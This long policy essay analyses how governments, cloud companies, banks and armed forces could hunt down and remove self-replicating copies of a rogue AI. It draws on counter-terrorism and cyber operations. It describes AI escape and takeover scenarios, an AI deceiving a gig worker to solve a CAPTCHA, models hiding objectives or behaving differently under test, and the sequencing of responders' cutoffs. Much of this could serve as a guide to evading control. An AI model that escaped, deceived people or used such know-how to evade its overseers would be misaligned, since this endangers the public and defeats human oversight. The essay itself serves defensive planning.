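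Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give data-centre controls their highest grade for readiness, meaning that no technical hurdle remains. Controls on consumer hardware get the lowest grade, meaning that no working prototype exists. They call the grades preliminary, but the gap between them is hard to dispute. Limiting sales of gaming chips, one of the measures they list, would also not affect the chips people already own.

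Model developers, cloud companies and data centres can all cut off a customer under their own contracts, usually at once, but American officials generally need a court order to make them do so. EU authorities have more power because the NIS2 directive lets them give large cloud companies and data centres binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, though a copy of the AI that pays its bills may not count as an incident. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models promptly, but the governor vetoed it.

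### Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies that verify their customers could stop copies of a rogue AI from opening accounts and renting servers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers (Arnold & Porter, 2024), and the department proposed a rule three years later. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). A draft bill in the U.S. Congress (2026) would also require cloud companies to verify foreign customers.

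The 2024 proposal would let a provider that could not verify a customer open a temporary, restricted account while it kept trying, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. The provider could also monitor an existing account more closely instead of closing it. Both options would work well in responding to a rogue AI, because they would spare many wrongly flagged customers from being cut off.

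Such a rule would intrude considerably on privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, points out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would have to demand documents from Americans too, to establish who was foreign. Providers would also have to keep foreign customers' payment details and a record of each login. Investigators would want those records when tracing a copy of the AI, so the objection is about who may see them and for how long. Requiring a court order for each request would address much of that objection.

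The rule that the Commerce Department did issue, in November 2026, aims instead to stop Chinese companies and others from using American chips in data centres abroad. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company from a restricted country. If the data centre refuses to identify its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

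The limit is far too high to catch a rogue AI. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At thirteen chips each, 57 copies of a top open model would fit under it, and a copy posing as a Dutch start-up would fall outside the rule however many chips it rented. The rule also may not last. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. Still, the rule makes data centres ask who is behind a customer, and a government could build on this by lowering the limit and dropping the list of countries.

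### Money

Air and colleagues give a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour for each chip. At that price, a large model on thirteen chips would cost roughly $9,000 to $19,000 a month, and a small model on one chip about $700 to $1,400. A copy that stopped earning would lose its server soon after its money ran out.

A bank freezes an account by refusing to let money leave it, usually because a court order or sanctions law requires this. Under sanctions law, a government publishes a list of names, and banks check their customers and payments against it. A copy of the AI using a stolen name would not match any name on the list, and adding the stolen name would mainly hurt the person it belongs to.

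American sanctions are also hard to apply to software that nobody owns. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. Parts of it were programs that no one could alter or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because something that nobody can own is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling doesn't settle whether sanctions could apply to a rogue AI. The computers hosting it and its wallets might well count as somebody's property, but sanctioning the AI itself would invite the same legal challenge.

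Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than many people think, because most currencies record every payment publicly. Investigators group addresses that probably share an owner, for example because a single payment draws on several of them, then follow the money to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. A rogue AI might have given the exchange a false identity, but the trail could also end at a cloud company the AI had paid, which would lead investigators to the server it rented.

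Stopping the money is much harder. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that 69% was still traceable but less than 4% was frozen. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens, such as Tether, may have the most useful control, since they can freeze tokens at an address without knowing who owns it.

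Research on terrorism suggests that financial controls achieve little against small groups. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment examined 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in western Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and most cells raised at least some of the money themselves, often from wages and savings, so banks had little chance of noticing. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost only $400,000 to $500,000, according to the official US commission. The commission came to see financial records as more useful for finding terrorists than for cutting off their funds.

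Larger organisations have been easier to weaken by cutting off their money. Islamic State had thousands of fighters to pay, and it halved their salaries around the start of 2016, after air strikes on its oil and cash stores and Iraq's decision to stop paying public employees in its territory. The air strikes make this weak evidence for banking controls, but it does show that regular bills make an organisation vulnerable to losing income. A copy of the AI that rents a server also has a regular bill, whereas a terrorist cell may need to pay for an attack only once. Financial controls should therefore work better against copies that rent servers than they have against terrorist cells, but they would push the surviving copies towards hijacked machines.

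### North Korea's remote workers

Thousands of North Koreans already earn money for their government by working remote technology jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. A UN expert panel estimated in 2024 that they bring in $250 million to $600 million a year. US agencies say that some earn more than $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, which would more than cover the rent for computers to run one large copy of the AI.

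The scheme depends on helpers in the employers' countries. An employer posts a laptop to a helper's address, and the helper plugs it in and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Christina Chapman ran such a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona and helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies. The jobs brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. A month earlier the Justice Department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts.

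Hiring checks often failed. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a worker who had passed four video interviews and a background check because he used the stolen identity of a real American with a clean record. The company's monitoring software detected malware loading on his new laptop, and staff isolated the machine in about 25 minutes. A cloud company or employer that relied only on documents would probably miss a rogue AI in the same way.

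The prosecutions did not end the scheme. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the year to mid-2025, 220% more than the year before. Better detection may explain part of the rise. Google's security researchers found that workers were looking for more jobs in Europe as American employers grew warier. Police could arrest the helpers but not the workers, most of whom live in North Korea, China or Russia.

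A rogue AI would have some advantages over North Korean IT workers. It could apply for many jobs at once and spend its earnings directly on servers instead of laundering them for a government. But it would have no state to protect it, and it would have to fake a face on video. Barnett and colleagues suggest that online work platforms, banks and cloud companies should require proof of identity, or at least proof that the user is human. That would make each new account harder to open, but it would not stop an AI that had a human accomplice like Christina Chapman, who helped the North Korean workers pose as Americans.

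### People who help

Most people who helped a rogue AI would probably not know what they were helping. In an early test of GPT-4, with a researcher operating the browser, the model got a gig worker to solve a "prove you are human" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. People like this need a warning and a number to call. Barnett and colleagues propose publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. Threatening unwitting helpers with prison would mainly discourage them from coming forward.

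Paid helpers may suspect that something is wrong but prefer not to ask. Fraud and money-laundering laws already cover many of them, if they lied to a bank or employer or moved money they knew came from a crime.

Others may help because they want the AI to survive. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their protest was legitimate and very different from hiding an illegal copy, but a rogue AI would need only a few people willing to hide one on a suitable computer at home.

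American law might not cover someone who knowingly hosts a copy of a rogue AI. One terrorism offence applies to anyone who knowingly supports a foreign terrorist organisation, but the government must first have designated the organisation, and a rogue AI is hard to describe as either foreign or an organisation. A related offence requires no designated group and covers support for any of a long list of crimes, including some damaging attacks on computers. But both that offence and ordinary aiding and abetting assume that a person commits the main crime, and an AI acting alone may not count as a person.

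Fagan (2026) is more confident, stating in a footnote to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that a host who knowingly facilitates illegal activity is generally liable. That is right if a person directs the AI. If nobody does, prosecutors could use a rule that treats anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it. This rule might cover a helper who starts a copy knowing what it will do. It applies much less clearly to someone who finds a copy on an old server and decides to leave it alone.

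A narrow new offence would be better than stretching the terrorism laws. Legislators could make it a crime to keep hosting or paying for a copy of the AI after receiving an official notice that identifies it, with a quick appeal for owners who think the notice is mistaken. People deceived into helping would not be liable before they received a notice, and prosecutors would not have to prove what the AI intended.

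### Bounties for capturing copies

Rewards could bring in help from people the police would never find. Fagan, a law professor, asks who owns an AI system that nobody can trace to a creator. If it sits on a company's private server, he would give it to the company. If it moves around the cloud, he would give it to whoever first gains decrypted access to it, much as the law gives a wild animal to the hunter who catches it.

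When an AI is harmful and hard to find, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty to the first person who captures or eliminates it. The government could also compete, and wouldn't have to pay the bounty if it won. He opposes automatically making the government the AI's owner because he thinks it would have little reason to hurry without rivals. He also notes that current law forbids hacking into accounts to seize an AI, so legislators would have to change the law.

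The comparison with a wild animal fails because an AI can be copied. Once a hunter catches an elk, nobody else can have it, but a hunter who captures one copy of a rogue AI leaves the others running and can secretly duplicate the captured weights. Under Fagan's ownership rule, the hunter could also sell the system legally. That may be harmless for an abandoned program that prepares tax returns, but for a rogue AI it would create a market in something the government wants to eliminate.

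Paying for each copy also rewards delay. At the growth rate of 0.1 a day from the earlier example, a hunter who found ten copies and waited a week could claim payment for about twenty, and a dishonest hunter could make more copies to claim for.

Paying for information would be safer. In 2005 Microsoft paid $250,000 to two people who had identified the author of the Sasser worm, although a similar offer for Conficker's creators produced nothing. A government could pay for each confirmed host that responders did not already know about, and pay less the longer the copy had been there. Informants would never need to break into a machine or handle the weights, and the law should forbid them to keep a copy.

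### What to cut first

Cutting off any one resource can warn the copies. Freezing a copy's money while its server keeps running is probably the worst way to begin, because the copy may have days to move before the cloud company closes the account. Telling the public could also warn the copies if they read the news. Banning accounts one by one over ten days, as Anthropic did, would be dangerous against agents that exchange messages.

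Responders should start with steps the copies are unlikely to notice. Companies can search their records, preserve evidence and quietly make new accounts harder to open. Before cutting off an agent, a model provider can read its logs to see whether it has installed a downloadable model somewhere. Cutting off the agent first would remove the best lead to that copy. Slowing an agent's requests may also give responders more time, because the delay looks like the result of ordinary heavy traffic.

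Responders should then cut off model access and other credentials, rented servers, and network connections to clusters together, within the same hour if possible. Banks and token issuers should freeze the AI's money at the same time or just afterwards, so that surviving copies cannot rent replacements. Warnings to the public and notices to hosts can follow immediately.

Delaying the main cut to find more hosts helps only if the search is going quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, growing by about 10% a day, and responders have yet to locate 20% of them. Cutting off the located copies now would leave 200 running. If another day of searching reduces the unlocated share to 17%, waiting would leave fewer, about 188. If it reduces the share only to 19%, waiting would leave more, about 210. This calculation leaves out any harm the copies do in the meantime. Responders should cut off a copy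 that is attacking a hospital at once, even if that warns the others.

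## Pursuing the network: what counter-terrorism offers

The number of copies that survive the main cut depends largely on how quickly responders can use one located host to find the next. Counter-terrorism forces have faced a similar problem for decades, because members of a terrorist network also hide, work in many places and change their habits when one of them is arrested. The best-documented attempt to speed up such a search is the US campaign against al-Qaeda in Iraq.

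### The raid cycle in Iraq

In 2003 General Stanley McChrystal took command of Task Force 714, the US special operations force in Iraq. In a public interview, the Brookings Institution's *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013), he recalls that the early strategy against al-Qaeda was to remove its top two figures and the next seven leaders. He came to think this would fail, because different people in al-Qaeda in Iraq chose targets, built car bombs, found drivers and publicised the explosions. His staff looked for a single component whose loss would stop the rest, and found none. They decided to go after the middle managers who kept the work going.

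The task force found these people through a cycle called "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse". Analysts identify a target and establish his current location, and a raiding team captures or kills him. Specialists then gather what information they can from prisoners, phones and papers, which analysts use to choose the next target.

The cycle was slow at first because different organisations handled different steps, and they lost time and information at each handover. Teams put captured phones and documents in sandbags and rubbish bags and sent them to headquarters, where they could sit unexamined for weeks. One raid might take two weeks to lead to another. By 2006 the task force could complete the cycle three times in a night, with the second and third targets unknown to it when the night began. It carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

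Much of the gain came from putting people in the same place. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, describes a joint centre where staff from the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies worked with the raiding teams, without waiting for senior commanders to make each decision. Constant video from aircraft also helped. In the Brookings Institution interview, McChrystal says that a raid that had once needed about 120 people, mostly to secure the surroundings, could now use 20. But cooperation took years to build, because some agencies sent staff they were glad to lose and others told theirs to share nothing.

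This method suits a search for copies. A captured host may contain the address its weights came from, addresses the copy tried to break into, stolen passwords and a cryptocurrency wallet, and any of these can lead to another host. Such leads soon go out of date, and the copies multiply in the meantime. At the growth rate of 0.1 a day used earlier, an unchecked population quadruples in two weeks but grows by only 3% in eight hours.

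Good analysis matters as much as speed. Suppose responders start with 50 known hosts, and each captured host leads them to an average of r others they did not know about. The search then finds 50 + 50r + 50r² + … hosts, or 50/(1 − r) in total if r is below one. It stops at 100 hosts if r is 0.5, and at 500 if r is 0.9. If r is above one, the search keeps growing until there are few hosts left to find. A copy of the AI that deletes its logs lowers r, and so does a responder who wipes a host before saving its memory. McChrystal saw no point in a raid if nobody could question the prisoner effectively, and seizing a host likewise does little to advance the search if nobody can analyse it effectively.

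American agencies would struggle to match this pace under PPD-41, because leads would pass between the FBI, CISA and ODNI much as they passed between organisations in Iraq in 2003. A joint team would need people from all three, engineers from the AI developer and the big cloud companies, and a prosecutor who can reach a judge at night. Police would need a warrant for most private computers, whereas the task force did not need one for each house at the height of its campaign.

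### Suppression instead of victory

The officers Shultz interviewed agreed that by the end of 2009 they had badly weakened al-Qaeda in Iraq. Violent incidents fell from nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 to fewer than 200. However, violence had kept rising for about a year after the raids reached 300 a month. It fell only after 30,000 more American troops began to arrive and many Sunni tribes turned against al-Qaeda in what became known as the Awakening. Shultz counts the raids, the extra troops and the Awakening as causes, and quotes research which found that the troops would not have stabilised Iraq by mid-2008 without the Awakening. The raids probably helped a good deal, though much of the evidence for this comes from the people who ran them. Iraq doesn't show that fast raids can defeat a network by themselves.

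The network also survived. General Raymond Odierno, the US commander in Iraq, called the remnant the "irreducible minimum", meaning a group that can still attack occasionally and that someone must keep weak. The last American troops left in December 2011. The survivors recruited Sunni militiamen whom the Iraqi government had dismissed, and in 2014 their successor, Islamic State, seized Mosul, the country's second-largest city.

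A government would probably need a permanent unit to keep hunting copies after the emergency ended. The last copies would be more dangerous than the last terrorists in one respect, because a beaten group has lost its experienced people, while a single copy keeps all the skills of the original. But a rogue AI has no source of recruits like the Sunni grievances that Islamic State grew out of and that no raid could remove. A shortage of suitable chips would also limit it, whatever the public thought of it.

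### How terrorist groups end

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. It counted 268 as having ended, meaning that most members also stopped using terrorism. Of these, 43% turned to politics, 40% were broken up by police and intelligence agencies, 10% achieved their goals, and 7% were ended by military force. But among groups that fought an insurgency, an internal war with more than 1,000 deaths, nearly half reached a settlement with the government, a quarter won, and 19% were defeated by armies.

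These figures cover only groups that ended, so they don't measure how often each method works. Police pursue almost every terrorist group, including the many that were still active in 2006. Jones and Libicki also had to choose one main cause for each group, even when several had contributed. Even if they misjudged a fair number of cases, military force would still be a rare cause.

One explanation for police success against terrorist groups is that officers are always present in an area, know the people and have better sources. No police force knows the world's servers in this way. Engineers at cloud companies and internet providers come closest, because they see the same machines every day. That is a good reason to build the response around them rather than around an outside force that has to learn each network from scratch.

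### Removing leaders

Researchers disagree about whether killing or capturing leaders helps. Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, is sceptical. Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, and Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, are more optimistic.

| Researcher | Sample | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jordan** | 298 removals of leaders between 1945 and 2004 in a first study, and over 1,000 cases in the later book | Groups that lost leaders and groups that did not | Losing a leader did not make collapse more likely, and large, old and religious groups were especially resilient |
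| **Price** | 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008 | How long groups lasted with and without such a loss | Groups that lost a leader were more likely to end, above all young ones |
| **Johnston** | 118 attempts in 90 campaigns against insurgents | Successful and failed attempts | After a success, campaigns ended sooner and governments won more often |

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Jordan's first study counted a removal as successful only if the group was then inactive for two years, while Price also counted groups that ended much later. Johnston's comparison is the most convincing because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, which makes governments that narrowly failed otherwise similar to those that succeeded. But his cases are insurgencies, and it isn't always clear which groups belong in that category. *No Silver Bullets*, a discussion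 of Jordan's book, points out that the features that make some terrorist groups resilient also make them resemble insurgencies, so researchers may be classifying similar groups differently. Hamas is a hard case under any definition. Its leadership has survived 81 targeting incidents, according to a 2023 NDU Press review, partly because of its bureaucracy and local support.

As Jordan explains in *H-Diplo ISSF Article Review*, Price's theory requires a leader who matters to the group's success and is hard to replace. Copies with the same weights meet neither condition. The task force in Iraq gained something from every middle manager it removed because the replacements were younger and less experienced, but a new copy of an AI is as skilled from the start as the one it replaces.

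Removing a copy therefore usually just reduces the population by one. The exceptions are copies that hold something scarce, such as the only password to a wallet or a record of what the others have learned, and responders should look for these copies first. A commentator in War on the Rocks argues that attacking a group's supplies and outside support generally works better than killing its leaders. For a rogue AI, this would mean concentrating on cutting off the copies' access to chips, accounts and money.

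### Breaking the links between copies

Copies without a leader may still rely on a few relays to exchange messages. In 2000 the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási studied networks in which a few nodes have very many links. Removing nodes at random barely changed the average number of steps between the remaining nodes, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it.

Reuven Cohen and colleagues worked out in the same year how much random removal a network can survive. Let k be the number of links a copy has, and let κ be the average of k² divided by the average of k. If the links are otherwise random, most copies can reach one another only while κ is above 2, and random removal breaks the network into small pieces once it reaches the fraction

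f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

Suppose 10,000 copies exchange messages, and 100 of them are hubs with 300 links each while the others have three each. Then κ is about 152 and f is 99.3%, so responders removing copies at random would have to remove nearly all of them to break up the network. Removing only the 100 hubs would also break it up, because the other copies would lose about half their links and κ would fall just below 2. If every copy had six links instead, there would be no hubs to target, and responders would have to remove 80% of the copies at random.

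Copies could probably set up new links within seconds, so responders would have to remove all the hubs at once. Even then, copies with their own weights would keep running. They could no longer divide up work or share what they learn, but responders would have almost as many hosts to find and fewer messages to trace. It is usually better to watch the hubs for a while before removing them.

### When a network splits

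Copies that lose contact may drift apart, and experience with armed groups suggests that this has drawbacks as well as benefits. Roughly a fifth of the groups in Jones and Libicki's data splintered, and the two researchers did not count these among the 268 that ended because their members went on using terrorism elsewhere. Kathleen Cunningham, Kristin Bakke and Lee Seymour found in 2012 that separatist movements with more factions had more violence against the state, more fighting between factions and more attacks on civilians. A splinter group can also threaten a peace settlement. The Real IRA broke away from the Provisional IRA in 1997 because it opposed the Northern Ireland peace process, and its bomb in Omagh killed 29 people the following year.

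Yet a split also helped the Americans in Iraq. Some of the Sunnis who joined the Awakening had earlier fought alongside al-Qaeda, and their switching sides may have achieved more than the raids. Responders might try something similar if copies of the AI compete for the same chips, for example by offering to leave a copy alone for longer if it reports the others.

This would be risky. Criminals' cryptocurrency-mining programs often delete rival programs from a hijacked computer, and the computer stays hijacked. In the same way, a copy that drove out its rivals would end up with more hosts, and responders would then face the strongest faction. Responders could accept information from one faction about another, but they should never give that faction computing power or access.

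### Capturing and questioning a copy

Identical copies of an AI share weaknesses, so capturing one could be worth far more than capturing one terrorist. In the Brookings Institution interview, McChrystal describes a prisoner who helped the task force locate the spiritual adviser of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Interrogators talked to him every day for weeks, appealing to his shame and his feelings for his family without threatening him. If an approach went wrong, they could not start again. Responders who hold a copy of the AI, by contrast, can restore it to the moment of capture, try many approaches in parallel and test removal tools on it.

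Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted this ability but were unsure whether the government should build it or borrow it from AI laboratories. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) propose studying rogue AI on a machine with no network connection and preparing dedicated response teams. They also want more secrecy, because AI models train on public discussions of how to detect and counter them, which they compare to handing an enemy one's war plans. Complete secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the plan, so a sensible compromise is to publish who decides what and keep the decoys and detection methods secret.

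There is some evidence that such study can reveal a model's motives. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Responders with a captured copy would have its weights, but would get the training data only if they could identify the developer and the developer cooperated.

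A captured copy may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may contain no information about where the others are. Copies may have come to differ from one another, so responders should capture several from unconnected hosts and compare them before assuming that a weakness found in one exists in all.

A captured copy might serve as an informant. After the FBI arrested Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec, in 2011, he stayed online and helped the agency identify at least eight other hackers. Responders could let a captured copy exchange messages with the others under close supervision, though it might warn them without anyone noticing. People who have been helping the AI would be easier to recruit, and prosecutors could offer them leniency.

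Using informants can do harm. "Stakeknife", a British army agent inside the IRA, was involved in serious crimes, and a police inquiry concluded in 2024 that his work had probably led to more lives being lost than saved. Responders would run a similar risk if they left a copy of the AI free to attack people because it was a useful source of intelligence. They should be allowed to do this only for a strictly limited time and with the approval of a senior official outside the investigation.

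### Threats and offers

Deterrence works only on an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour. Generous and colleagues doubt that a powerful rogue AI would do so, and expect sanctions, legal liability and even force to lose much of their effect. Threatening to delete one copy may have little effect if a thousand others are pursuing the same goal. Responders could instead promise to act first against any copy that attacks people, so that copies that hold back last longer. But if responders intend to remove every copy eventually, they can offer only a delay.

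A government could go further and promise to keep the weights in secure storage, as Anthropic promised in 2025 to do with its publicly released models, or to let one copy run in a sealed data centre. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because an AI with something to lose has more reason to avoid conflict. The main objection is that rewarding an escaped AI gives others a reason to escape. The AI would also have little reason to trust the government, since no court would enforce the bargain for it.

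Jones and Libicki found that groups with narrow goals were the most likely to reach a settlement. This is encouraging if the AI's goal is a badly specified task. Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face might stop if their operator told them the test was over. Sending such a message would take almost no effort, and responders could first test it on a captured copy. This approach would be much less likely to work on an AI that always seeks more computing power, because no offer would stop it for long.

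One copy's promise would not bind the others. A terrorist leader can order a ceasefire, and Jones and Libicki mention an argument that hierarchical groups negotiate more readily than networks do. But identical copies would probably respond similarly to the same offer, so responders could test it on captured copies before sending it to the rest. If 90% accepted in the laboratory, perhaps most of the free copies would too, but the estimate could be badly wrong because a captured copy has less to lose by agreeing. Responders should judge acceptance by actions they can check, such as a copy revealing its host and shutting down.

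### Whether to open a channel

Players in RAND's exercise wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it. Police negotiators often keep hostage-takers talking without conceding anything, because this gives police time and information. Talking with copies of the AI could reveal what they want, whether they still agree with one another, and perhaps where some of them are.

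A channel would also let the AI influence the people at the other end. Generous and colleagues cite experiments in which models were better than people at persuasion tailored to the individual. Negotiators' questions could also show the AI how much responders know. Unlike a hostage-taker surrounded by police, the copies may benefit from delay. If responders stopped removing copies for two weeks of talks, the population could quadruple.

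Opening a channel to the AI is therefore reasonable only if responders keep removing copies during the talks. Negotiators should communicate only by text, know nothing about planned operations and have no power to grant requests. A separate team should read every exchange for signs of manipulation. Ministers should make the harder decision of whether to offer the AI anything. They would have little reason to bargain if responders could clear the hosts anyway, but promising to store the AI's weights might be a small concession if copies controlled a hospital's systems.

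The players also asked for rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent. The rules should specify who may negotiate, because companies under attack might otherwise make their own deals, as many ransomware victims do. A company could get its systems back by giving a copy of the AI money or a server, and the copy could use either to spread.

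## What armed forces could add

Some computers hosting the AI will stay beyond the reach of police and companies, because they are in a country that refuses to help or in a building whose owner refuses entry. Armed forces can sometimes reach them. They have units trained to break into foreign computers, intelligence on foreign networks, communications that work without the public internet, transport, and the means to seize or destroy a building. Nobody built any of this for use against a rogue AI. Generous and colleagues call rogue AI a blind spot in defence doctrine, because military planners expect their opponents to be people.

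### Breaking into computers abroad

US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's hacking and network defence, carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expects to carry out more in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Its commander, Joshua Rudd, also directs the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. He tells Congress in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that holding both jobs lets him make decisions quickly. The NSA might notice a transfer between two foreign servers that no police force would hear about, but its officers might refuse to share the lead because acting on it could reveal how they got it.

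The best-documented military operation of this kind is Glowing Symphony, which attacked Islamic State's media network in 2016 to stop the group from publishing propaganda and recruiting online. NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) reports that an analyst noticed the group ran its worldwide output through just ten core accounts and servers. The team got in partly through a phishing email, then spent months mapping the network and collecting passwords. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) dates the authorisation to 8 November 2016. Operators then logged in as the group's own administrators, locked them out and deleted their files. Later they made the sabotage look like ordinary computer trouble, such as slow downloads, so that members blamed one another.

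Accounts conflict on how long the effect lasted. Three people who knew the internal reviews told NPR that most of the servers were still down six months later. But David Sanger and Eric Schmitt of the New York Times, quoted in the blog post *Success*, reported that the group had restored the material or moved it to other servers. In its own assessment, Cyber Command claimed a "significant reduction" in the group's online campaign, according to SecurityWeek. Ash Carter, the defence secretary at the time, was "largely disappointed" with the command's work against the group, according to CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command’s growing pains in its mission*.

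The best outside evidence of the operation's effect is a study, cited by Martelle, of English-language extremist activity on Twitter. Activity fell sharply in November 2016 and had not recovered by the following April. Islamic State was losing territory in the same months, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the operation. The team also kept working, and was still inside the group's networks three years later. Any lasting effect probably came more from that continued work than from the first night.

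Much of the difficulty was political. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* reports that the hosting sites were spread over 35 countries, many of them allies, and that officials argued over whether to tell them. The United States eventually notified about 15 countries and pursued targets in five or six, and the launch slipped by weeks, according to The Washington Times (2017). If the number of copies of an AI grew by 10% a day, it would increase about sevenfold during a three-week delay. Internal reviews also described the vetting of targets as "lengthy and difficult", and the command had nowhere to store the terabytes of data it captured.

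The precision that the team developed for the operation would also be useful against a rogue AI. Islamic State's files often sat beside other customers' data, so the team ran months of small missions to prove that it could delete them without damaging, for example, hospital records on the same server. Responders would need the same precision to remove a copy of the AI from a shared server abroad. Targeting central accounts, as the operation did with the ten core accounts, would work less well. Islamic State's staff struggled to rent replacements from a war zone with few usable bank accounts, whereas a copy with its own weights can keep running without any central account.

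Cyber Command's 2020 action against the Trickbot botnet had the narrower aim of keeping criminals from using it to disrupt the US presidential election. Trickbot had infected more than a million devices since 2016, according to CyberScoop. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reports that twice in ten days, someone with access to the botnet sent infected machines a command to disconnect from the operators' servers. Records of millions of fake victims also appeared in the operators' database. US officials expected the action only to distract the operators for a while.

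US Cyber Command sent the first command in its operation against the Trickbot botnet on 21 September 2020, and by 14 October the botnet was recruiting machines again, according to security companies quoted in TechTarget's *After a brief pause, Trickbot rebounds from takedown efforts* (2020). Days later one of them, Intel 471, found most of the control servers had stopped responding, though a few still worked in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. By then Microsoft had begun its own takedown through the courts. Healey (2021), in *When Should U.S. Cyber Command Take Down Criminal Botnets?*, thinks the military operation held Trickbot back long enough to protect the election, but found no sign that Cyber Command and Microsoft had coordinated. If a military and a company acted against a rogue AI without coordinating, the first to act could alert the AI's copies before the other was ready.

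Disrupting a rogue AI for three weeks is useful only if other responders use that time to remove copies of it. The same disruption can be enough on its own to protect an election that will be over within three weeks, but the danger from a rogue AI has no end date.

Healey would allow military action against criminal malware only if five conditions are met: the danger is imminent, it is severe, the malware is mostly overseas, a major adversary state is connected to it, and nobody else can do the job as well. A rogue AI with no state behind it would fail the fourth condition. Healey exempts terrorist groups from the test and expects governments to bend the condition about adversary states in an emergency. For a rogue AI, it would be better to drop that condition openly and keep the other four, which would still leave American home computers to the police.

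### Searching allied networks by invitation

Cyber Command also sends teams to search other countries' networks for intruders at their governments' request. These "hunt forward" missions grew from about five in 2018 to about 25 in 2024 (MeriTalk, 2024). Rudd counts more than two dozen in 2025, and over a hundred deployments to more than 30 countries in recent years. The teams often publish the malware they find so that others can search for it too.

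A team looking for a rogue AI could bring file fingerprints and software from captured copies, and show local staff how to use them. An invitation also removes most of the legal difficulty. But two dozen missions a year is only about one a fortnight, and Rudd admits that his force is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Several of the countries with the most PlugX infections, such as China and Iran, would not invite American soldiers. The teams would do the most good by working on a few networks where a copy could cause deaths, such as a power company's, and giving local technicians a tool to use everywhere else.

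### Communications and transport

If copies of the AI can read ordinary email, responders need another way to talk. Armed forces can lend satellite terminals, radios and access to classified networks. Few cloud companies or hospitals have the equipment or the security clearances, so someone has to issue both and test the equipment beforehand. Military systems are also not fully separate from civilian ones. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that important Pentagon networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps.

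Armed forces could also provide logistical support, which is less dramatic than their other contributions but possibly more useful. A large clean-up would need people to deliver replacement equipment, collect disks as evidence and keep generators running at hospitals whose systems are offline. Soldiers are good at this kind of work, though most could not examine a server. Soldiers with that skill are scarce, but some already help respond to domestic cyberattacks. When an attack overwhelmed the city of Saint Paul in July 2025, Minnesota's governor called in the National Guard's cyber specialists.

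### Seizing or striking a data centre

A government can usually send police to a data centre inside its own borders and have the operator cut the power. Military force may be needed when armed people protect the site or a foreign government refuses to act.

Seizing the building is better than destroying it if troops can hold it long enough, because engineers can then save the memory of the running machines, take the disks and find out where else copies have been sent. But a copy of the AI might see the troops approaching on the building's cameras and start sending its weights elsewhere. Someone has to cut the cables before the soldiers reach the gate, because a ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary for a data centre, can send a terabyte of weights in under a quarter of an hour.

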